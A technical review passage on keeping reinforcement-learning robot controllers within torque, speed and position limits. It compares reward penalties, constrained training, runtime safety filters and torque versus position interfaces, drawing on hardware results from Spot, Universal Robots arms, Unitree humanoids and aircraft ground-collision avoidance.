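Software usually limits the torque even when the policy has full access. Chen and colleagues clamp it at ±33 Nm, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz clip it to what the motors can produce, and Li and colleagues limit it through a muscle model. These limits protect the motors, but most leave enough torque to hurt someone.

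### Penalties

The simplest way to discourage dangerous behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Chen and colleagues gave their policy up to 1 point per second for walking at the requested speed, and subtracted 0.0002 points per second times the square of each joint's torque in newton metres. Holding one joint at the 33 Nm limit therefore reduced the reward by 0.0002 × 33² = 0.22 points per second. Training still favours high torque whenever it increases the rest of the reward by more than the penalty.

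This penalty also does not mark where the limit is. An increase from 32 to 34 Nm would raise the penalty only from 0.20 to 0.23 points per second. The penalty encourages the policy to save effort, while the clamp enforces the limit. Kim and colleagues gave torque even less weight. Only 0.05 of the maximum 1.7 points their policy could earn at each step depended on keeping the torque low.

Policies can also exploit combinations of rewards and penalties. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used five rewards and 11 penalties. At low speeds, their robot took unusually long to swing its legs, probably because this increased a reward for time with the feet in the air. The only effect was an odd gait, but engineers would struggle to predict how 16 terms would affect the robot's behaviour in a rare emergency.

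### Constraints as Terminations

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the limits from the goal. The policy maximises its expected reward while keeping each type of violation within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ε

At step t, r is the reward and c measures any violation. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and ε is the violation budget. Lagrangian methods multiply c by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the policy is over budget, so engineers can choose an acceptable level of violation instead of guessing a penalty weight. But these methods are often unstable, according to *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024). The budget also limits only the average violation, so it can allow one severe violation if the other steps are safe.

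Chane-Sane and colleagues propose a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations, which limits how often violations occur. Any violation during training creates a chance that the policy will earn no further reward. For each constraint, the chance is

δ = p_max × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

with the ratio capped at 1. If the policy breaks several constraints at once, the largest δ counts. The simulated robot keeps moving, and the algorithm reduces the policy's later rewards by the factor 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average as ending them at random.

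Suppose the torque limit is 3 Nm, the policy applies 3.6 Nm, the largest recent violation was 2.4 Nm and p_max is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/2.4 = 0.0625, so the policy loses 6.25% of its future reward, or about six steps of steady reward with the paper's γ of 0.99. Ten such violations in a row would reduce its future reward by almost half. As the policy improves, the largest recent violation shrinks, so the same 0.6 Nm excess brings a larger penalty.

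p_max determines how strict each constraint is. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for hitting the ground with the body or knees and for excessive force on a foot. For torque and most other limits, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set it to 1 for every constraint, the policy learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never receives a useful reward.

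They tested the method on Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint was over the limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for their version of an earlier constrained method. On the real robot, this ranged from 0.08% on stairs to 1.1% on a platform about as high as the robot's body. The average was again 0.5%, or 0.3 seconds per minute. These percentages measure how often the torque exceeded the limit, but not by how much.

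A second version, which treated walking at the requested speed as another constraint, completed 90.6% of the obstacle attempts instead of 79.4%. It also exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Solo-12's policies sent position targets to a PD controller with a very low stiffness, 4 Nm/rad. The method could also train a torque policy, but this experiment does not show how well that would work.

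### Training with a filter and then removing it

Engineers can also use a safety filter during training and remove it before deployment. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines such a filter with a penalty. At each training step, the filter corrects any unsafe command, the simulated robot follows the corrected command, and the policy loses reward for needing the correction.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, and the barrier rule limits its approach speed to twice the remaining distance per second, or 1 m/s. If the policy commands 1.5 m/s, the filter lowers this to 1 m/s. Before weighting, the policy loses 0.5 points for exceeding the permitted speed and 1 − e^(−0.5²/0.5²) = 0.63 points for the difference between its command and the safe one. The second penalty cannot exceed 1 point, which stops a large correction from overwhelming the rest of the reward. The policy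 avoids both penalties only if it commands 1 m/s or less.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The policy reached its goal in 99.0% of them with the filter running and in 92.7% without it. A policy trained the ordinary way reached its goal in 51.4%.

Most of this improvement came from the penalty, since a policy trained with the penalty but no filter reached 91.9%. Filtering during training made a clearer difference when the task included random disturbances. Without a runtime filter, the success rate was then 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone. Training with a filter but no penalty works poorly because the policy comes to depend on the filter.

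The team also trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid. In hardware tests with no filter running, the robot steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm risers on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. Yang and colleagues argue that working without a filter suits real robots, because a filter needs a reliable state estimate and sensors are noisy. Their barriers covered the distance to obstacles and the position of the swinging foot, and the policy output joint angles rather than torques, so the tests do not show that a policy can learn to respect joint torque limits in this way.

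### Low violation rates, but no bound for a given state

These methods produce policies that rarely break their limits in states like those in training, but they don't give a bound for any particular state. Constraints as Terminations aims to limit the probability of a violation, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Suppose a robot enters an awkward crouch once every 1,000 steps, and its policy exceeds the torque limit every time. That adds only 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate. If a customer uses the robot for a job that requires the same crouch all day, the rate could approach 100% with no change to the policy.

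The CBF-RL paper proves that the filter's barrier rule, written for continuous motion, still works in a simulation with short time steps, apart from an error that shrinks with the step size. The proof doesn't extend to the policy running without the filter, because nothing then forces its output to satisfy the rule. A Simplex system, by contrast, guarantees safety from every state in its recoverable region, provided that its model is right.

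Testing can bound the average rate of dangerous errors, but it takes a long time. If robots work for n hours without a dangerous error, the true rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a policy as it would on a PL d safety function would have to show less than one dangerous error per million hours. That would take 3 million hours without one, or 18 months for a fleet of 500 robots each working 4,000 hours a year. Retraining the policy would restart the count, and the result would apply only to similar work.

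A simulator with 4,096 robots, as in several of these projects, could cover 3 million robot-hours in a month even at real-time speed. But it would miss any danger that depends on something the simulation leaves out.

Training the policy to respect limits is still useful alongside the other protections. A policy that stays within its limits 99.5% of the time will rarely need a filter to correct it, so the filter will interfere less with its work.

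### What manufacturers allow

On a commercial robot, the manufacturer decides how directly a policy can control the motors. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* describes the low-level interface for the company's quadruped, Spot. Developers need a special licence, which the *RL Researcher Kit* bundles with a simulator and premium hardware servicing. For every joint, the developer's program sends a target angle, a target speed, a torque and the two PD gains. The robot adds the PD torque to the commanded torque, so setting the gains to zero gives pure torque control.

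Spot still clamps the commanded positions and torques to its own limits. Every command must include an expiry time, so a crashed program cannot leave a joint pushing indefinitely. The developer can also set a maximum joint speed, and the robot goes into a safety state if any joint exceeds it, but the program has to include this limit in every command.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, used the licence to run Spot at 5.2 m/s, compared with 1.6 m/s for the standard controller. An earlier version of their policy reached only 3.8 m/s, and the speed rose after they corrected the joint friction and the motors' torque-speed limits in their simulation. Because the policy outputs target angles, the result shows that a robot can use much more of its motors' range without a torque interface. The simulation left out limits on Spot's power supply,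 which still slowed the swing of its legs at high speed.

Universal Robots gives developers easier access to joint torque. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported in May that the company had developed an interface for commanding the torque of every joint on its collaborative arms at 500 Hz. The company aimed it at research and AI, and Nvidia used a test version to train a robot to assemble gears. The interface is now a standard feature. Universal Robots warns that it "bypasses several compliance features" and that users are responsible for keeping the robot within its safety limits.

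The safety limits stay active under Universal Robots' *direct_torque* command, and the robot stops if it violates them, according to the command's manual page. If the program misses a time step (2 milliseconds at 500 Hz), the arm returns to position control.

| | Spot | Universal Robots arms |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Special licence | Standard feature |
| Command rate | 100 to 333 Hz recommended | 500 Hz |
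| Response to excessive speed | Safety state, if the developer has set a limit | Stop at the configured safety limit |
| Response to missing commands | The last command expires | Return to position control |

The arm also compensates for gravity. According to ROS's *reverse interface* documentation, a command of zero torque holds the arm still if the controller has the correct weight for the arm's load. An unexpected 2 kg load 0.8 metres from the shoulder would leave about 16 Nm uncompensated, and the arm would start to sink unless the policy responded.

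A policy can quickly bring the arm to its speed limit when nothing resists the motion. Every violation of a safety limit on the real robot will interrupt its work, so developers have a practical reason to include those limits as constraints in training.

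## Does a position interface make a learned policy safer?

Most learned policies send their commands to a PD controller, which then drives the motors. Developers who command pure torque on Spot or a Universal Robots arm work without that controller. Whether they lose any protection depends on how it would respond to a bad command.

### A free target gives a free torque

Inverting the PD law, as Muraccioli and colleagues did on the Unitree H1, gives the target angle that produces any chosen torque τ:

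q_cmd = q + (τ + Kd q̇) / Kp

For example, a joint is at 1.0 rad and turning at 2 rad/s, with Kp = 100 Nm/rad and Kd = 5 Nm·s/rad. To get 80 Nm of torque, the policy sends a target position of 1.0 + (80 + 10)/100 = 1.9 rad. The spring term is then 90 Nm, the damping term subtracts 10 Nm, and the joint receives 80 Nm.

A policy can also learn on its own to use position targets to control torque. Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019), in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, point out that a policy that also sets its own gains can choose targets far from the robot's real path just to get a certain torque. They discouraged this by penalising the squared difference between each target and the joint's angle one step later. The penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't prevent the policy from choosing such targets on the robot.

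The equivalence is exact only at the moment of the command. If the limb in the example has an inertia of 1 kg·m² and moves freely, the torque falls from 80 to about 67 Nm over the next 20 milliseconds as the joint speeds up and approaches its target. But if someone's hand blocks the joint, the torque rises to 90 Nm, because the joint stops and the damping term vanishes. The PD controller therefore weakens a bad command when the limb moves freely, but not when it presses on a person.

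Slow policies can also use the conversion from torques to position targets. *Tune to Learn* recorded torques at 500 Hz during a simulated block-stacking task, converted them, and replayed the targets at lower rates. At least 90% of the replays at 20 Hz still succeeded, with both soft and stiff gains.

Restricting position targets to the joint's permitted range helps only near the ends of that range. With Kp = 900, a knee in the middle of the GR-3's 2.36 rad range could still be commanded to produce 1,062 Nm, almost three times what its motor can deliver. At 0.06 rad from the end, the proportional term can command only 54 Nm toward the stop. The restriction therefore protects the gears and end stops more than people. On the real H1, a policy that sent only position targets exceeded its joint torque limits about nine times a second.

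### Limits that restore protection

Engineers can limit how far the joint's target angle is from its measured angle, how fast the target moves, or the torque itself. The table compares these limits for a limb with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², Kp = 900 and Kd = 60, ignoring gravity and assuming the policy always pushes as hard as each limit allows.

| Limit | Torque after 50 ms if the joint is blocked | Torque after 200 ms if the joint is blocked | Speed if the joint is free |
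|---|---|---|---|
| Target within 0.05 rad of the measured angle | 45 Nm | 45 Nm | At most 0.75 rad/s |
| Target moves at no more than 1 rad/s | 45 Nm | 180 Nm | About 1 rad/s |
| Torque of no more than 45 Nm | 45 Nm | 45 Nm | 9 rad/s after 200 ms, and rising |

The first limit is the most protective because it caps the spring term at 45 Nm, which the damping term fully cancels at 0.75 rad/s. With only a torque limit, the policy can keep moving the target far enough ahead of the joint that the spring term always exceeds the damping term.

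A rate limit gives a monitor time to react, but the torque on a blocked joint keeps growing, and the virtual spring stores energy. If a person blocks the joint with a hand and pulls the hand away after 200 milliseconds, the limb jumps forward at more than 2 rad/s.

Researchers already use both kinds of target limit, mainly to make learning easier. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank et al., 2023) describes policies that output a small change instead of a complete target. One version adds the change to the joint's measured angle, which limits how far the target can be from the joint. The other adds it to the previous target, which limits only how fast the target moves. The two are almost identical in code, but if a person blocks the joint, only the second lets the target keep moving away from it.

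*Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that enforces the distance limit by replacing each proposed action with one that keeps the target close to the robot's current position. The paper proves that the force the controller applies then stays below a set maximum, as does the robot's speed after the next step if nothing is touching the robot. The proof assumes that at least one permitted action exists, a weakness it shares with safety filters.

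Scaling a policy's output does not by itself keep torque commands within limits. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* states that its scaling does so for the Unitree G1. But each unit of output adds a quarter of the maximum torque, so at the default pose the commands stay within the limits only for outputs up to 4. Another G1 policy, in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), limits its outputs to 8. With the first paper's scaling, an output of 8 would command twice the maximum torque.

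Tight limits on position targets also take away force that the robot needs. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, trained policies to move simulated human bodies so that both the motion and the forces on the ground matched recordings of 129 people. The policies' position targets could differ from the recorded motion by at most a fixed angle, α. At the recorded pose, a joint with stiffness Kp can produce a torque of at most αKp, so a motion that needs a torque τ requires a stiffness of at least τ/α. During running, the standard stiffness was too low in up to half of the frames in which the knee and ankle were carrying load.

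### What the inner loop adds

A PD controller reads the joint's angle and speed many times between policy outputs, so it can correct a disturbance before it appears in the policy's observations. Jammot and Özdil tested how much this matters by delaying the observations by 20 milliseconds, without retraining the policies. Survival, the share of each episode completed before the body fell, dropped from above 90% to 3.3% for torque policies and to 65.6% for position policies with fixed gains. More stable methods of calculating the PD torque kept the position policies' survival at 84% to 89% despite the delay.

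This is the clearest evidence that a position interface can prevent accidents, although it comes from simulation and the policies had not trained with such a delay. A torque policy trained with realistic delays should tolerate them better. Kim and colleagues included delays in training, and their torque policy walked on a real 100 kg biped.

The two interfaces also fail differently if the policy's program crashes and its last command stays in force. A constant torque of 10 Nm would accelerate a free limb with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² to 5 rad/s in half a second. With a position interface, the limb would move to the last target angle and stay there. This is an advantage for an arm, but a walking robot would probably fall in either case. Giving each command an expiry time also removes much of the difference between the interfaces.

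However, the PD controller can itself become dangerous if its damping is too high. For a free joint with inertia I and a controller that updates every h seconds, the damping must satisfy

Kd < 2I / h

A foot with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² under a 200 Hz controller can tolerate a damping gain (Kd) of at most 4 Nm·s/rad. Above the limit, each correction reverses the joint's motion and makes it faster, and the torque can flip between its positive and negative maximums. When the foot is on the ground, the ankle drives the weight of the whole body, so a gain that works then may be unstable once the foot lifts. In Jammot and Özdil's simulation, the standard ankle damping was above the stability limit in every frame of the leg's swing.

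### Soft gains do not make a soft robot

Low gains do not guarantee a gentle robot, although engineers often choose them for that reason when a robot will touch people or fragile objects. In *Tune to Learn*, an arm policy with low gains resisted a push more strongly than one with high gains because the two were trained differently. The low-gain policy trained with random pushes and a reward that fell sharply if the arm left its pose. The high-gain policy had a less strict reward and a penalty for changing its commands quickly.

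The team measured stiffness by applying a steady force and recording how far the arm eventually moved, so the result applies to sustained contact. In a sudden collision, the gains still determine the response until the policy's next output, up to 20 milliseconds later at 50 Hz. Low gains can therefore soften the first moments of an impact, but they are a poor guide to how hard the robot will press afterwards.

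The rest of the study examined how gains affect learning. For imitation, the researchers converted the same recorded torques into targets for many combinations of gains, so every policy learned from nearly the same motions. They ran each policy 100 times on six simulated tasks, such as hanging a mug and unloading a dish rack. Soft, heavily damped gains gave the highest success rates in all six. These policies predicted their targets less accurately, but the controller reduced the effect of each error. According to the paper's formula, cutting Kp to a quarter of its value halves the typical position error that a given prediction error causes.

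The result held on a real Franka arm, where the team collected 100 new demonstrations for each of four extreme gain settings. Soft, heavily damped gains did not make the robot harder to teach, either. In 1,297 trials, 12 operators did about as well with them as with the other gains after adjusting how strongly the arm responded to their input.

Reinforcement learning was far less sensitive. Across seven tasks, including walking on a simulated G1, it produced policies with success rates above 99% at all four extremes, although the training settings had to be retuned for each one.

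Stiff, heavily damped gains transferred worst from simulation to hardware, even though with them the simulator had matched the real arm's response to smooth test motions more than ten times as closely as with the other gains. The arm oscillated once a policy was controlling it, and varying the simulator's settings by 10% during training did not remove the oscillation. A good match in open-loop tests is therefore poor evidence that a position-controlled robot will be stable when running a policy.

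These experiments support using soft gains with strong damping as a starting point for imitation learning, and avoiding very stiff gains on hardware. They do not show that either choice protects a person, because they measured task success and motion errors, not injuries or contact forces.

### Which interface is easier to learn with

Earlier researchers mostly compared interfaces by how well policies learned. Peng and van de Panne (2017), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, trained a simulated biped, dog and raptor to imitate seven motions with four kinds of output: torques, muscle activations, target angles and target speeds. Target-angle policies matched the best result on every motion and learned fastest on five of the seven. Torque policies were among the worst and lost more performance when run at a lower rate. Target-angle policies were also among the most robust to random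 pushes.

The figures moved only in two dimensions, and their torque limits may have been higher than a real machine's. Peng and van de Panne expected torque control to do better on some tasks, such as controlling how stiffly a robot responds to contact. Bogdanovic and colleagues tested such a task, in which a one-legged robot had to hop and land softly on ground of uncertain height. Torque policies failed completely in simulation. The best policies chose both position targets and gains, softening the leg just before landing and stiffening it to push off.

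Aljalbout and colleagues extended the comparison to a real Franka arm, with about 250 trained policies covering 13 kinds of output. Policies that output target speeds transferred best overall. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) found the same for policies that use a camera to pick up or push a block, but did not test torque.

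On the real arm, Aljalbout and colleagues added a smoothing filter and a rate limiter to every interface except torque. Those layers, rather than the interfaces themselves, could have made the other policies safer, so the hardware comparison with torque doesn't isolate the interface's effect on safety. When the team added the rate limiter to the simulation as well, learning became much worse. They attribute this to the policy being unable to observe the limiter's internal state.

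Actuators also affect stability. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a torque policy walked well at 0.4 m/s but became unstable at higher speeds because the hydraulics could not deliver the torque it commanded. A position policy was most stable when its training included a model of the actuators. The torque policy was trained without that model, so the experiment is stronger evidence that ignoring slow actuators in training can make a policy unstable than that torque control is weaker in general.

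Researchers at the Lamarr Institute offer an explanation for these mixed results. If the policy and the inner controller update at the same rate, position, speed and torque commands differ only by a linear calculation, which could be the last layer of the network. The choice of interface mainly affects where learning starts and what the robot tries first. Different interfaces worked best for two robots with the same locomotion goal, and policies that worked with one interface could often be adapted to another with similar results. For legged robots, *GPO* (2026) likewise describes torque control as making exploration and stability harder because no servo steadies the joints. That makes torque policies harder to train, but it does not mean that a successful one is more dangerous.

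### An arm that worked with one servo and failed with another

A 2026 discussion on the Universal Robots forum, *[UR5e] direct_torque*, shows how much can depend on the control loop that carries out a policy's commands. A user wanted a UR5e arm to pick up and move a USB device using a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motions. The policy sent target angles at 50 Hz and completed the task reliably with the manufacturer's own position servo.

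The user hoped that a softer controller would avoid safety stops during contact, so they wrote a PD controller that ran at 500 Hz and sent its output through the arm's *direct_torque* command. None of five configurations completed the task:

| Friction compensation | Smoothed targets | Damping at the three largest joints | Picked up the device | Final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
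| Older version | No | 60 Nm·s/rad | No | 393 mm |
| Older version | Yes | 60 Nm·s/rad | No | 340 mm |
| Newer version | No | 60 Nm·s/rad | Yes | 294 mm |
| Newer version | Yes | 60 Nm·s/rad | Yes | 358 mm |
| Newer version | Yes | 90 Nm·s/rad | Yes | 95 mm |

In one run, the tool drifted steadily sideways from 330 mm to 420 mm, where the arm made a safety stop. The user's explanation is that the joints never quite reached their targets, and the policy's corrections made the resulting errors worse.

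This is plausible from the arithmetic. The three largest joints had a Kp of 900, so if friction compensation leaves 5 Nm uncancelled, a joint can stop 0.0056 rad short, which is over 4 mm at the end of a 0.8 m arm. A moving joint also lags behind its target by q̇Kd/Kp. With a Kd of 60, a joint turning at 0.5 rad/s is almost 2 degrees behind, and the smoothing adds about another degree. The user reported that raising Kp reduced the error but caused oscillation.

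A respondent who works on Universal Robots' software library recommended a similar PD controller but said its gains were not fully tuned. The respondent knew of no separate torque limit in the command. The user's script limited torque to 150 Nm at the three largest joints and 28 Nm at the others, so an error in that script could have removed the only limit apart from the arm's safety system.

The policy sent position targets in both set-ups, and only the controller that followed them changed. A policy that works with one position controller can therefore fail with another, so test results for a policy apply only to the controller used in the tests. One user's account cannot show how often such failures occur, and it is not evidence that torque control is less safe, because the policy never chose a torque. The safety stop also worked with *direct_torque*, so the arm's final protection did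 not depend on the manufacturer's servo.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Jammot and Özdil come closest to a fair test, because they gave the torque and position policies similar authority and then introduced faults. But their bodies were simulated, and they measured falls and tracking errors instead of harm to people. A decisive experiment would use a real arm with force sensors on a dummy, and would compare four versions of the same policy:

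- torque commands
- torque commands with damping added in the drive
- position commands with free targets
- position commands with targets held close to the measured angle

All four would need the same torque and speed limits, update rates and tuning effort. The researchers would then delay the sensor data, freeze the policy's output, start the arm in unfamiliar poses and block its joints. They would also replace the policy with a program that searches for the most harmful commands, since ordinary trials may never produce them. They would mainly measure the peak and sustained force on the dummy.

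If free position targets do as much harm as torque commands under the hostile program, the algebra above is right and the interface offers no protection against a bad policy. If they do less harm when data are late or the output freezes, the inner loop protects against those faults. The second version would show whether damping alone accounts for that benefit. Distinguishing a 5% rate of dangerous contacts from a 1% rate would take about 280 trials per version for each type of fault, far more than were used in any hardware test of a torque policy described so far.

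## Do the guarantees hold on real machines?

A safety proof for a Simplex monitor or a filter applies to a model of the robot. The real robot may be heavier than the model, its sensor readings are late and noisy, and its motors deliver slightly more or less torque than commanded. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the system departs significantly from it. One remedy they describe is to build the uncertainty into the model, so that a weaker form of the guarantee holds for every robot within stated bounds.

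### How a model error becomes a margin

The barrier rule for joint speed allows an acceleration of at most λ(q̇_max − q̇). Suppose the joint's real acceleration can exceed the filter's prediction by up to δ. A policy that always pushes as hard as the filter allows can then produce

q̈ = λ(q̇_max − q̇) + δ

At the speed limit the first term is zero, so the joint keeps accelerating at δ. Above the limit the first term is negative, and the two terms cancel when

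q̇ = q̇_max + δ/λ

The δ/λ margin comes from this. It was 0.5 rad/s in the earlier example, with λ = 20 per second and δ = 10 rad/s². A joint that starts at the limit is already 0.32 rad/s over it after 50 milliseconds.

Muraccioli and colleagues give a corresponding margin for position limits, and this margin scales with δ/(αβ). With α and β both at 10 per second, the same error allows a joint to overrun its limit by 0.1 rad, or nearly 6 degrees.

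A given torque error produces a larger δ on a light limb, because δ is an error in acceleration. An error of 10 Nm on a limb with an inertia of 1 kg·m² gives the δ of 10 rad/s² used above. On a foot with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m², an error of only 1 Nm gives a δ of 100 rad/s² and a margin of 5 rad/s, which equals the speed limit in the earlier example.

A larger λ shrinks the margin but makes the filter more sensitive to delay and noise. If the speed measurement is d seconds old and the policy keeps pushing, the joint settles at its limit without overshooting only if λd is below about 0.37. If λd is above about 1.57, the joint oscillates with growing swings. At λ = 20, the filter can tolerate a delay of 18 milliseconds before the joint overshoots, more than the 9 milliseconds that Menlo measured on its humanoid. At λ = 75, it can tolerate only 5 milliseconds. An error of 0.1 rad/s in the measured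 speed changes the permitted acceleration by 2 rad/s² at λ = 20 and by 7.5 rad/s² at λ = 75.

Engineers need to know δ to calculate a safety margin in advance. Muraccioli and colleagues instead chose their gains and margins by experiment on each robot, so their hardware tests show whether the filter helps in practice, but not whether a robot stays within a margin calculated beforehand.

### An arm bolted to a table

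The Kinova Gen3 arm is close to an ideal case for a filter because its base is fixed, it has no feet to strike the ground, and it accepted torque commands from the filter at 1,000 Hz.

Muraccioli and colleagues first checked whether the filter interfered with safe motion. The policy moved the arm's hand back and forth between two points 200 mm apart for ten cycles, well within every limit, so the filter should have changed nothing. They found no statistically significant difference between the paths with and without the filter, and a further test bounded any difference at 0.5 mm.

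In the next test, the arm started from the unfamiliar pose that had led the unfiltered policy to a shutdown. It stayed within its limits with either version of the filter. The guarantee held on this machine, although the test covered only one policy and one unfamiliar pose.

### A humanoid with the wrong mass

The Unitree H1 was a much harder test. The team found that the official model's mass was wrong by more than 8 kg. They added known masses to the model, which brought it closer to the real robot but did not make it exact.

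A disturbance observer compensated for part of the remaining error. It compares the robot's momentum with the momentum the model predicts and attributes the difference to an unknown external torque, which the filter then includes in its calculations. Eight kilograms of missing mass, acting 0.15 m from a knee that supports it, would add about 12 Nm. That torque changes slowly enough for the observer to estimate it. But a foot striking the ground changes the torques within milliseconds, and the observer's estimate lags because it is smoothed to suppress noise. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, for example, the estimate would still be missing 61% of a sudden change 5 milliseconds later.

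The team ran the H1 for about a minute in each of three modes, with a walking policy trained by Constraints as Terminations. This table gives the number of violations per second on the real robot, added up across all joints:

| Limit | Policy alone | TorqueTask filter | FDTask filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
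| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better filter reduced the total by 92%, but 97% of that reduction came from torque. A torque limit is the easiest to guarantee because it applies to the filter's own output. It holds even if the model is wrong, and a simple clamp on the command would have enforced it just as well.

Speed limits are a better test of the proof, because the robot's speed depends on how its body responds. Speed violations fell by 24% with TorqueTask and rose by 26% with FDTask. At these rates, a one-minute run would have about 63 violations with the policy alone, 48 with TorqueTask and 79 with FDTask. Differences of that size could be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that the filter reduced speed violations on the real H1. The policy had also never trained with a speed limit, which the team added only in the filter.

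In simulation, both filters eliminated all violations. The filters and the simulated robot followed nearly the same equations, so δ was close to zero. Muraccioli and colleagues consider the difference between simulation and hardware consistent with their margin formula. They also suspect that the observer's lag at each footfall contributed to the speed violations on hardware.

Without a filter, the policy also did worse on the real robot. Although it had been trained to respect the torque limits, it broke them 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on hardware. Model errors therefore weaken limits learned in training as well as those enforced by a filter, but a filter or clamp can still enforce the torque limit exactly.

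Model errors also removed most of FDTask's advantage over TorqueTask. FDTask is designed to preserve the policy's intended acceleration. In simulation, its average deviation from that acceleration was 14.3% smaller than TorqueTask's, but on hardware it was only 0.9% smaller. To achieve this, FDTask changed the torques nearly five times as much on average, and its largest change across the joints was 273 Nm, compared with 39 Nm for TorqueTask.

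Computation took about 0.35 milliseconds per cycle on average, well within the 2.5 available, but a guarantee would need the worst-case time.

### Two filters on a Unitree G1

Morton and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated their chopping test on a real Unitree G1. In simulation, a filter on the torque was the least restrictive way to keep the hand out of the forbidden zone. On the real robot, the same filter allowed small violations, particularly when the hand moved fast. They attribute these to modelling errors, such as friction and inertia that the model leaves out or gets slightly wrong.

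They filter both the reference motion and the torque. The first filter gives the policy a safe motion to follow, so the second has less to correct. The filters also fail for different reasons, the first when the policy overshoots the reference motion and the second when the model of the robot's dynamics is wrong.

How well a torque filter works also depends on the policy, even though the theory covers any policy. In simulation, Morton and colleagues ran 100 chopping trials with each of two policies, SONIC and TWIST2, at between half and twice the normal speed. With the torque filter alone, the hand was in the forbidden zone in 3.10% of frames with SONIC and 0.28% with TWIST2. Adding the second filter reduced SONIC's figure to 0.29% and its average worst intrusion from 6 mm to a quarter of a millimetre.

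Training was also not enough to keep either policy within limits that were known in advance. When the reference motion required the robot to cross its arms, the arms collided in more than 37% of frames with either policy. With both filters, collisions fell to 0.02% of frames or less.

### Falling within every limit

Muraccioli and colleagues used simulation to study falls, because repeated falls would have damaged the real H1. They ran each controller 200 times from the same set of random starting conditions. A trial ended when the robot fell, 60 seconds passed, or the robot exceeded a limit by a set amount, such as 1 degree for a joint's position or 5% for its speed.

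In the first test, the robot had to walk fast on flat ground with a policy trained to keep its ankles closer together. Without a filter, 84% of trials ended when a joint exceeded its limits and 16% when parts of the robot collided. The median trial lasted 2.59 seconds, and clipping the torque made no difference.

With a filter, the joints stayed within their limits and the body parts stayed apart, so every trial ended in a fall rather than a violation. The median duration rose to 2.96 seconds with FDTask and 3.10 seconds with TorqueTask. These longer durations do not show that the filter improved the robot's balance, because the unfiltered policy stayed up for about as long when the team let it continue after breaking a limit.

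The filter became infeasible only in the second test, on uneven ground made of tilted boxes. The infeasibility rate was about 5% with TorqueTask and 11% with FDTask. The proof does not apply at those moments, which occur when the robot is stumbling and most needs protection. The team tried two fallbacks, opposing the joints' motion and returning to the policy with its torque clipped, and found no significant difference in how long the robot stayed up.

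Even in simulation, the filter's clean record on flat ground did not carry over to difficult terrain. Without a filter, 79% of trials on uneven ground ended in joint violations. With one, between 42% and 53% ended in falls. Only the filter versions that returned control to the policy ever reached 60 seconds, so many of the other filtered trials must still have ended in joint violations. The median trial lasted 10 to 11 seconds with every controller.

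### What a violation means for a person

In these experiments, a violation means that a joint exceeded a limit on position, speed or torque, or that two parts of the robot came too close together. Most violations would cause no injury. For example, a brief torque spike in a knee may wear the gears without affecting anyone nearby. The violation rates on the real H1 also don't measure how far or for how long the robot exceeded each limit, so a reduction from 10.04 to 0.80 violations per second does not mean that the robot became 92% less dangerous.

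A robot can also injure someone without violating any of its limits. None of the H1's limits concerned people, so a permitted leg swing could hit a bystander. Falls are a greater concern. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* lists the H1 at 47 kg and 5.9 feet (1.8 metres) tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 415 joules. A person underneath would absorb only part of that, but the limb in the earlier chest-impact example could carry at most about 1.6 joules.

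To show that a filter prevents injuries, researchers would have to measure contact forces on a dummy, including during falls. They would also have to make the filter's limits depend on where people are.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Runtime protection has a much longer service record in fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, entered service with the US Air Force in 2014. It uses satellite positioning to predict the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified advanced controller and the pull-up is the fallback.

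Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with normal flying, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose. The system therefore waits until the last moment to intervene. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot can override it.

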